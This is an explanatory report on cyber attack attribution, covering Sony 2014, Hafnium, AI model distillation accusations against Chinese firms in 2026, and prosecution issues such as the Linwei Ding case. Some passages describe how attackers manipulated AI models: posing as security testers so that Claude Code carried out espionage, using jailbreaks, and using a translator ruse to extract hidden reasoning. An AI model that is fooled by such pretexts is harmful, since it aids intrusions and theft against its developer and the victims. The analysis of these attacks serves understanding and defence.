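On 24 November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at Sony Pictures, a Hollywood studio, and then published its emails and unreleased films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader.

On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It said that the malware resembled programs North Korean hackers had written before and contained internet addresses linked to known North Korean systems, and that the tools were similar to those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. It added that it could not share everything because it had to protect its sources.

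Many security researchers were unconvinced, because other hackers could have copied the code or used the same servers. The security firm Norse suggested that a former Sony employee was involved. North Korea denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation.

More evidence came out in stages. On 7 January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said the hackers had sometimes forgotten to route their traffic through other machines and connected from IP addresses that only North Koreans used. Later that month the New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which helped explain why officials were so sure. In September 2018 prosecutors released a criminal complaint of more than 170 pages against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. In it, they traced email and social media accounts that connected the Sony attack to other operations, including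 the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

The sceptics judged the public evidence fairly, though they were very probably wrong to doubt North Korea's role. If the government had released only the December list, outsiders would still have good reason to hesitate.

Egan and Wright take the case as evidence that a government can correctly identify an attacker long before it can publicly explain how it knows. The best evidence in December 2014 may have come from inside North Korea's networks, and publishing it would have ended the NSA's access. Prosecutors took almost four years to assemble the public evidence that eventually settled most doubts. A strict duty to publish evidence before naming an attacker would have forced the US government either to expose its source or to say nothing while a foreign government threatened a film studio and its audiences.

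But Comey's point about the addresses came out less than three weeks after the first accusation, with no obvious serious harm, so the FBI could probably have included it in that accusation. The United States had also imposed new sanctions on North Korea on 2 January, before the public had heard this evidence. Eichensehr's rule looks reasonable for evidence like Comey's and much too demanding for evidence like the NSA's. A workable version would probably let a government accuse first and require it to give the public a fuller account later, though somebody would have to enforce that requirement.

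### Who decides, and why then?

The victim, a security firm, a single agency, or ministers from several countries can decide to go public. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a group it called Hafnium was exploiting flaws in its Exchange email software. It described the group as state-sponsored and operating from China. The United States, Britain, the EU and others made their own accusations together on 19 July.

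Their wording differed. The United States had a "high degree of confidence" that the hackers were affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Britain was "almost certain" that a Chinese state-backed group was responsible. The EU, whose members all had to agree, said the hacking had come from Chinese territory. A joint accusation carries more diplomatic weight, but its wording may become weaker as more governments have to sign it.

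Microsoft needed customers to install a fix that day, so it had little reason to wait. Governments wanted to influence China and had allies to bring along. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, argue that what counts as a successful accusation depends on its goal, and they describe several:

| Goal | What the accuser would probably want to publish |
|---|---|
| Get defenders to act | Technical details, quickly |
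| Make the attacker waste time rebuilding tools | Technical details, in quantity |
| Establish what states should not do | The state's name and the rule it broke, with allies |
| Deter or pressure the state | The state's name, with sanctions or another penalty ready |

Evidence that naming attackers deters them is weak. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that public exposure had not deterred later attacks but had been followed by pauses in the groups' activity. Exposure may therefore give a developer a few months' respite. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, gave a more practical reason for publicly saying that Russian military intelligence was exploiting a particular flaw. She said network administrators patch a flaw faster when they know that a spy service is exploiting it.

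Egloff and Smeets list four things that can help or hinder a public accusation: the intelligence behind it, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical situation, and what the government plans to do next. A government with excellent evidence may wait for a trade negotiation to end, warn the attacker privately, or never make a public accusation. Readers can therefore infer little from a government's silence about how strong its evidence is. In their framework, Egloff and Smeets also assume that governments do not deliberately blame the wrong party, but readers may not always want to assume this when an accusation is convenient.

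Companies also have commercial reasons to accuse or to stay quiet. A dramatic report advertises a security firm's ability to catch spies, but a firm with customers in the accused country may prefer to say nothing. Eichensehr warned in Defense One that if the US government leaves accusations to private companies, it risks losing control of the story and of how legal norms develop.

### Anthropic accuses a Chinese state group

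On 13 November 2025 Anthropic accused a state of cyber espionage, and no government publicly joined the accusation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. The hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and it did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts over the next ten days, and contacted the authorities and some of the victims.

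The full report calls the group, GTG-1002, "Chinese state-sponsored" without qualification. In a shorter post the same day, Anthropic wrote that it had "high confidence" in this. Neither text explains the basis for the attribution. China's foreign ministry replied that the company was making accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

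Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for the attribution in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets matched what the Ministry of State Security would want. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more that he could not reveal.

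The holiday is a better clue than the hours because it makes an operator in Perth or Manila less likely, though employees of a private Chinese company take holidays too. The overlap with earlier state groups would be the strongest evidence, but outsiders don't know which groups Anthropic meant, how closely the activity matched, or whether anyone could have rented the same infrastructure.

Security specialists complained mainly that they could not check or use the report. The researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more detail about what the AI had done. SC Media noted that no intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution,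 but added that this did not make the attribution wrong.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. This is a fair answer to the complaint that defenders got nothing, at least for those who received the indicators. It doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether China was responsible, unless a recipient publishes its own view.

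Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned why a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would use an American company's product, where somebody would probably notice, instead of a private model. She suggested that the hackers may have wanted to be seen. A simpler possibility is that Claude was the best tool available and they expected to go undetected for a while, as they did.

Under Unit 42's rules, analysts could have marked such a cluster as suspected state activity immediately, but would normally have watched it for six months before treating it as even a temporary group. The rules allow exceptions when the data are unusually rich, and Anthropic had such data because it could read the hackers' instructions to its model. Two months may have been long enough, but no one outside Anthropic could judge that.

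Anthropic has since become more careful in places. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than "high confidence" but may only be loose phrasing in a summary. Anthropic also published indicators for several newer groups. It described one as "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group, and gave an operator's handle, which other researchers can look for.

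Anthropic also published details about a Chinese-speaking group whose members probably live in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one was applying for hacking jobs at a security company. Their targets and collection work resembled a state's, but Anthropic did not name an agency that directed them. Describing a suspected state link this way is more informative because readers can see what the evidence does and doesn't support.

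### Could an independent body do it?

*Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 Microsoft-commissioned report from RAND, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Experts from universities, technology companies and research groups would investigate major attacks and publish their methods and findings for others to review. Governments would have no formal role, so that a country that distrusts the US or Chinese government might still believe the findings.

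Excluding governments would also mean losing their intelligence and legal powers. In Tarn's case, the consortium could have examined the logs and confirmed the link to the bank, but it could not have forced the hosting company in Rotterdam to hand over its records, and it would have had no source in the ministry. The consortium could often check a claim about an activity cluster but not one about who gave the order, which is usually what people dispute.

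The consortium would also depend on victims to open their systems. OpenAI might hesitate to show its logs to a panel that includes experts from Google. The firms with the best data also sell security services, so the consortium would need rules about who could work on which case.

Eichensehr (2019), in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, favors keeping many accusers even if a central attribution body exists. Private accusations are often faster and more detailed than official ones, and companies sometimes name attackers when governments would rather not. Several investigators with separate evidence can also catch one another's mistakes.

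The United States had a narrower body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that began work in 2022. It studied how serious intrusions had happened and what others could learn from them, and generally left attribution to the agencies. In 2024 it reported on how hackers linked to China had stolen US officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had published a theory about how the hackers got a crucial key, then learned that it had no evidence for it. The company corrected its account in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would.

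The board was examining the Salt Typhoon intrusions at phone companies when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The board had weaknesses, since some members worked for competitors of the companies under review and it could not compel anyone to testify.

Even so, a similar board would have been useful after the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026. OpenAI's outside reviewers examined only one week, whereas a board could have asked for the records from May and June. If OpenAI had refused, the board could at least have said so in public.

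## How did US agencies come to blame six Chinese companies for copying American models, and what followed?

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which the copier collects through customer accounts. It involves no break-in, and no weights leave the developer's servers. In 2026 American developers and agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation through accounts that hid who was using them. The accusers had to work out who was behind those accounts, much as Tarn had to with the server in Rotterdam. The developers and agencies publicly named the same companies and published unusually specific accusations.

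Acceptable and unacceptable distillation use the same technique, but they differ in whether the original model's developer has given permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, distinguishes "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation. Tarn could train a small, cheap model on the answers of its large one. A rival could collect the same answers through false accounts and use the same training method.

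### Anthropic's evidence in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so few of these accounts would have looked suspicious on their own.

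Anthropic therefore looked for accounts that behaved alike. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. An analyst can treat those accounts as something like an activity cluster, then try to connect it to a company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic said connected them to the company |
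|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers there |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

Request metadata is information sent along with a question. Anthropic did not specify what it found. It may have been a username, since coding tools often send the names of folders on the user's computer, which can include the user's name.

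Account names and payment cards would have been less useful because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. An investigator who looked only at the accounts might identify the reseller but not the company using it.

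The content of the requests gave weaker clues. In the DeepSeek campaign, someone asked Claude to write censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. DeepSeek would want those to satisfy Chinese censors, but so would all its Chinese competitors. The MiniMax evidence seems better, because Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

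Anthropic had "high confidence" in all three attributions and said that industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. It also said it was making the evidence available, but its post only describes the evidence, so readers can't check whose profile the metadata matched.

OpenAI and Google made similar accusations that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. Google also reported coordinated campaigns by Chinese companies. Logs from three developers are better evidence than repeated accounts of one developer's logs, but the three aren't fully independent because Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI labs.

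### How the government joined in

Michael Kratsios's White House memo of 23 April based its accusation on government "information", according to PC Gamer. It described proxy accounts and jailbreaks but did not identify the source of the information. The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander". TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name. Anthropic had already named the same three companies.

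Anthropic added Alibaba to its accusations in a letter to senators on 10 June. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the letter blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab for 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which is again not much for a programmer.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 15 July, and a week later Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had been public only since 1 July and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

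Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that Fable 5's outputs explain the whole of K3, but a weaker answer to the claim that they improved it. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, which takes months, and then adjust it with a much smaller set of examples, which can take days. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests that a prepared company can start collecting answers almost immediately. Two weeks was probably too short to build K3 but may have been enough to improve it.

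### What the agencies said about each company

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI released their joint advisory, AA26-251A, which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies named in the State Department's cable. The table follows the summaries in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

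| Company | American models it allegedly copied from | When | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Since late 2024 | Reasoning, legal work and AI agents' use of tools, for V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT and Gemini | Since at least mid-2025 | Coding and maths; GPT-4o for Kimi K2, Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Customer service and agents, for Qwen |
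| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | No dates in either summary | Reasoning and training data, for M2 |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agents, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Many of the requests went through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that sell access below the official price and make the buyer hard to trace. Some operators automatically removed identifying metadata, the kind of evidence Anthropic had used in February. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work across them. If a developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

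Reasoning was a particular target because developers usually hide it. A model often works through a problem in a long private text before it answers, and a student model learns more from that text than from the answer. According to the agencies, DeepSeek asked models to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer they had already given. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) describes a more unusual method that Anthropic found. The operator told Claude it was a translator and asked it to put its previous "working memory" into Japanese, using only the katakana script.

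The agencies also said DeepSeek's claim that training V3 had cost $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's own technical report had already said that the figure covered only the final training run. The dispute over cost doesn't settle how much distillation contributed to V3. Of the models SecureWorld lists for DeepSeek, only the GPT-4 variants were available early enough to have helped with the original V3, which came out in December 2024, a month before R1. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out after R1, in 2025, and may have contributed to DeepSeek's later updates.

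### How much can outsiders check?

Release dates are public, but most of the case depends on records that outsiders don't have.

| Claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Thousands of accounts acted together | The developer, and partly its cloud and payment providers |
| A company's employees were behind them | The developer, if the metadata is as good as it says |
| The company used the answers to train a particular model | The accused company; others have to infer it |
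| The Chinese government probably knew | People who can read the intelligence, if there is any |

Anyone can question a finished model and look for signs of copying. Soon after its release, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, but it could have learned to do so from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text already on the web.

The agencies' findings also may not be independent of the developers'. The advisory repeats Anthropic's February report that MiniMax changed targets within 24 hours, and its description of DeepSeek's reasoning prompts closely resembles Anthropic's. Intelligence agencies may have confirmed these details from their own sources. If they only repeated them, the names of three agencies on the advisory add little to Anthropic's account. The lists of accused companies differ in at least one way, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model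 Distillation* notes that Anthropic blamed seven Chinese labs and the agencies six.

Blaming the Chinese government requires a larger inference than blaming the companies, because neither of the main clues shows what anyone in the government knew. An employee's username may show who sent a request. If thousands of coordinated accounts were used for months to target skills that the company's next model needs, it is very hard to believe that a few employees were acting alone.

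The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the scale American analysts use, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. SecureWorld points out that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction and treats awareness as an inference. The phrase also doesn't specify when the government became aware. Beijing knew about the accusations by April, when its embassy denied them. The claim would be more significant if officials knew in 2025, before anyone complained publicly, but no public evidence shows that they did. Even then, knowing about the campaigns would be much less than ordering them, and probably would not make the state legally responsible.

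### What did China and the critics say?

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

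This is a fair reply to officials who talk as if distillation were itself theft. But it does not address the fake accounts, which are the main difference between ordinary distillation and what the agencies described. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web. Their silence is weak evidence, since lawyers would probably advise it whether or not the accusation was true.

Some critics object to the word "theft". Shen quotes experts who point out that a model's output is not copyrighted. A company that lies to open an account breaks the developer's terms of service, but that is a breach of contract, not the "heist" that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American developers face copyright lawsuits. That makes their complaint look hypocritical to some people, though it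 doesn't affect who was behind the accounts.

The developers also gain commercially from the accusation. Customers may be less impressed by a cheap Chinese model if they believe it is mostly a copy, and tighter restrictions would weaken a competitor. Anthropic argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for controls on chip exports. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, then a few months from selling shares to the public, wanted the government's help against Alibaba.

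Anthropic has something to gain from the accusation, but it can still be right, and no one else has these logs. Its interest is a better reason to doubt its claims about how important distillation was than its claims about who did it. Anthropic would take a considerable risk by inventing links to a rival's staff, even without naming them, but it could easily overestimate how much the rival had learned from Claude. EconoTimes notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

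### Did naming them change anything?

The companies do not seem to have stopped. If Moonshot's alleged copying of Fable 5 used the public version, it happened in July or later, at least four months after Anthropic first named the company. In September Anthropic reported almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. It attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba, which it had accused in June. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) adds that operators linked to Moonshot had used Claude to analyse surveillance camera images.

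The rise from 16 million exchanges to 200 million may exaggerate the growth, because Anthropic had also become better at finding these accounts. For example, its June figure for Alibaba was 28.8 million exchanges, for a period that overlaps with the later one. The campaign may have grown very quickly after 5 June, or Anthropic may have found many exchanges it had missed.

Developers have had more success with technical defences. Anthropic changed its API so that new accounts on several models can no longer edit the messages around Claude's recorded reasoning, a common way to extract that reasoning. The restriction covers every account on its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One unnamed person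 said this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation.

If that is right, it is the clearest sign so far that a countermeasure worked. But a company that is behind schedule may want to blame its American competitors. Three days earlier, Z.AI had released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches much larger ones, so it was still making progress by some means.

Anthropic can use these defences to block a trick without knowing whether Moonshot or StepFun is using it. The agencies also recommended secretly giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers, which is harder to justify because detectors make mistakes. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 10,000 are distilling, and its detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 9,000 distillers and 9,900 ordinary customers. Identifying the people behind an account would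 help, since the developer could check who they were before secretly degrading their service.

Sanctions require a named target, and the government has mostly held back from imposing them. News outlets reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to listed firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration waited in order to avoid friction with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the panel included DeepSeek over help to China's military and spies, which is a separate issue from distillation. By mid-October the government had put no company on the list for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not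 Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

The most damaging measure may be a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for much of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the gap between its major releases could double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The rule applies to Chinese companies generally, so the government didn't have to prove that any of them had copied Claude.

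In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese labs. He went further in July in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Events since then support his doubt that accusations deter anyone, but the reported delay at Z.AI is some evidence that he was too pessimistic about making distillation harder.

### Earlier attempts to stop hackers by naming them

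Research on state hackers has found similarly modest effects, such as the pauses after exposure in the Columbia University study. A longer test began in May 2014, when the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015, while Washington was openly considering sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain.

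The security firm FireEye counted 262 intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Its report, *Red Line Drawn*, published in June 2016, showed that intrusions fell sharply from mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. That timing fits the indictment, as well as Xi's reorganisation of the army and his campaign against corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. FireEye thought several of these causes had contributed.

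Another weakness of the study is that FireEye could count only the intrusions it noticed. FireEye thought the remaining groups had become more selective, and more skilled hackers would also leave fewer intrusions for it to find. CrowdStrike, which watched its own customers' networks, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to China had tried to get into seven American companies in the weeks after the agreement. The first attempt came the day after the two presidents announced it.

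Whatever caused the decline, it did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was violating the agreement. The episode suggests that indictments, a credible threat of sanctions and a direct deal between leaders may together reduce hacking for a few years. It provides little evidence about whether public naming alone would have done so, because the United States never tried that for long.

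AI companies could be easier to influence than the army officers accused of hacking. Alibaba, unlike an army unit, has foreign customers and shares that trade in New York. But while China's government agreed in 2015 that stealing trade secrets for companies was wrong, in 2026 it defends distillation as normal practice. A company that stopped would therefore get no credit for it at home.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. There is no public evidence that either government has used the channel to raise distillation. It could be more useful for an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where the two companies connected the intrusion to its source after one asked the other about it early on. An American developer that found a Chinese model's agents in its network could ask, through the two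 governments, whether someone in China was running a test. The Chinese developer would still have to check its logs and answer honestly.

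## What does it take to turn an attribution into a criminal case?

To bring a criminal case, prosecutors need a named defendant, a specific offence, and evidence they can show to a jury. An attribution can be correct and still provide none of these. An intelligence agency with a source in a foreign ministry may be almost certain that the ministry has Tarn's weights, but prosecutors can't put a ministry on trial, and the agency won't want its source to testify.

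### From arrest to verdict

A US federal case usually starts with a complaint or an indictment. A complaint is a sworn statement, normally by an FBI agent, that a judge reads before approving an arrest. An indictment comes from a grand jury, a group of 16 to 23 citizens who meet in secret and normally hear only the prosecution's side.

| Decision | Who makes it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest on a complaint | A magistrate judge | Probable cause |
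| Indictment | At least 12 grand jurors | Probable cause |
| Keeping a defendant in jail as a flight risk | A judge | More likely than not that no bail conditions would bring him back to court |
| Conviction | All 12 trial jurors | Proof of every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt |
| Acquittal after a guilty verdict | The trial judge | No rational jury could have found some element proved |

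Probable cause means roughly a fair probability, which can be below 50%. Courts refuse to put a number on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but it clearly requires much more. In the simplified version of Tarn's case, investigators became 92% confident that the state group was responsible. That is more than enough for probable cause, but if juries convicted everyone at that level of confidence, about eight in every hundred people they convicted would be innocent. The 92% also applied to the group as a whole, so prosecutors would still have to show which member did what.

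Grand juries rarely decline to indict. In 2010, they declined in 11 of the roughly 162,000 cases federal prosecutors pursued. This is partly because Justice Department policy tells prosecutors to bring charges only if they expect to win at trial with admissible evidence, so many weak cases never reach a grand jury.

### Why a confident judgement may be useless in court

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Grand jurors can hear it, but trial jurors mostly can't, partly because the Constitution gives defendants the right to question the witnesses against them. An intelligence report that the contractor's manager ordered the theft may be hearsay twice over, because the source told an officer, who wrote it down. To use it, prosecutors would probably need the source to testify.

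Ordinary business records are an exception, so a Tarn engineer can usually get the company's login records admitted by certifying how its systems produce them. A defendant's own words are also admissible against him. If prosecutors charge the manager, they can use the messages in which he assigned the job, as long as the former colleague or someone else can show the messages are genuine.

Secret intelligence can still help as a lead. If the source names an email account, FBI agents may find enough independent evidence to get a warrant for it, and prosecutors can then show the jury the emails. Defence lawyers object that this can hide where a case began and prevent them from challenging it. When prosecutors use evidence derived from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, they have to notify the defendant, although he rarely sees the application for the surveillance.

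### The Classified Information Procedures Act

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980, largely to deal with "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal classified information at trial to make the government drop the case. Under the Act, a judge decides before trial which classified information can be disclosed.

Prosecutors search the relevant agencies' files for anything that would help the defence. They can ask the judge, without the defence present, to let them hand over a summary instead of the original. A defendant who wants to use classified information must say so in advance, and the judge decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, whether it is relevant and admissible. The government may offer a substitute, such as an agreed statement that a foreign service had access to a server on 4 May. The judge should accept it only if it leaves the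 defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. If no substitute meets that standard and the government still refuses to disclose the information, the judge can exclude a witness's testimony or dismiss the charge.

CIPA does not let prosecutors convict someone with evidence that he cannot see. What the agency knows can even make a case harder to prosecute. Suppose the source in the ministry also reported that a second contractor had the password to the Rotterdam server. The programmer's lawyers could use that to argue that someone else took the weights, so prosecutors would have to disclose it in some form. If every form of disclosure would identify the source, they might have to abandon the case.

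### Gaps in the custody of logs

Prosecutors also have to show that the evidence has not changed since the company collected it. Suppose Tarn's engineers copied the login records on Monday but calculated the file's fingerprint only on Thursday, and three people could have edited the file in between. The defence would ask about that gap, especially if one of those people had a grudge against the engineer whose account the intruder used.

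Judges usually admit records with a gap in the chain of custody and let the jury decide how far to trust them. Such a gap seldom ends a case by itself, but it may create reasonable doubt if the case depends on a single log. Since 2017, federal rules have let a qualified person certify a digital copy by its hash (a digital fingerprint) without testifying, so hashing records early can prevent much of the argument over whether a copy is authentic.

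AI developers have started to use models for forensic work, as Hugging Face did in July, but a jury can't question a model. A model's conclusion that a certain person was responsible is therefore of little use to the jury. A human expert would have to show them the footage, logins or files that led to that conclusion.

### How a victim describes a secret in open court

To prove the theft of a trade secret, prosecutors have to show that the information was valuable because others didn't know it, and that its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. A developer may fear that the trial will make the secret public.

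Federal law requires judges to protect trade secrets in these cases. They can let only the defence team and its experts see technical documents, seal filings, and let jurors read exhibits that the public gallery can't see. The owner can explain under seal why the material should stay confidential, and giving it to the court does not by itself end its legal protection. However, the defendant has to see enough of the evidence to fight the charge, and has a right to a public trial. Finding him an expert is awkward in AI, because most people who understand how to train a frontier model work for the owner's competitors.

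Prosecutors can sometimes avoid the problem by charging an attempt or a conspiracy. In 1998 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Hsu*, a case about an anti-cancer drug, that such charges don't require proof that the information was a trade secret, as long as the defendant believed it was. An FBI agent can therefore offer worthless documents to a would-be buyer and keep the real ones out of court.

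The defence can argue that a developer with weak security did not take the reasonable measures the law requires, particularly if the developer has publicly admitted its weaknesses, as Anthropic has. This argument probably has little chance of success, since the law doesn't require measures that would stop an intelligence service.

### Theft and economic espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) and the theft of trade secrets for anyone's benefit (18 U.S.C. § 1832).

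| What prosecutors must prove | Theft (1832) | Economic espionage (1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The information was a trade secret | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without permission | Yes | Yes |
| It related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Yes | No |
| He intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically | Yes | No |
| He intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner | Yes | No |
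| He intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | No | Yes |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |

An "instrumentality" includes a company that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the government ordered the theft or that the defendant was its agent.

Unlike attribution to a state, this test depends on what was in the defendant's mind. If the programmer thought he was stealing Tarn's weights for the contractor's private customer, but his manager had secretly promised them to the intelligence service, an analyst could correctly attribute the theft to the state. The programmer would be guilty only of theft. If he believed the weights were going to the intelligence service, but his manager sold them to a start-up instead, he could be guilty of economic espionage even though the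 service never received anything.

### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the indictment, in May 2022 he began copying material from company files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Google did not notice for more than a year and a half.

Google noticed in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. He told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Later that month Google learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up, Zhisuan. It locked his laptop, searched his older network activity and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. FBI agents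 searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, and arrested him that March.

Prosecutors at first charged the former Google engineer only with theft. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* explains that he faced one count of each crime for each category of secrets. The files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. Some were chip designs that gave Google an edge over its cloud rivals, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

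Google's upload records and the copies the FBI found in Ding's accounts were strong evidence that he took the files. The evidence that he meant to help China's government came mostly from his efforts to raise money. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes how he cited China's national AI policies in presentations to investors. In late 2023 he also applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, writing that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power.

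In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported that on 29 June Judge Vince Chhabria refused him an acquittal or a new trial but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved that Ding intended to benefit China's government. On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place.

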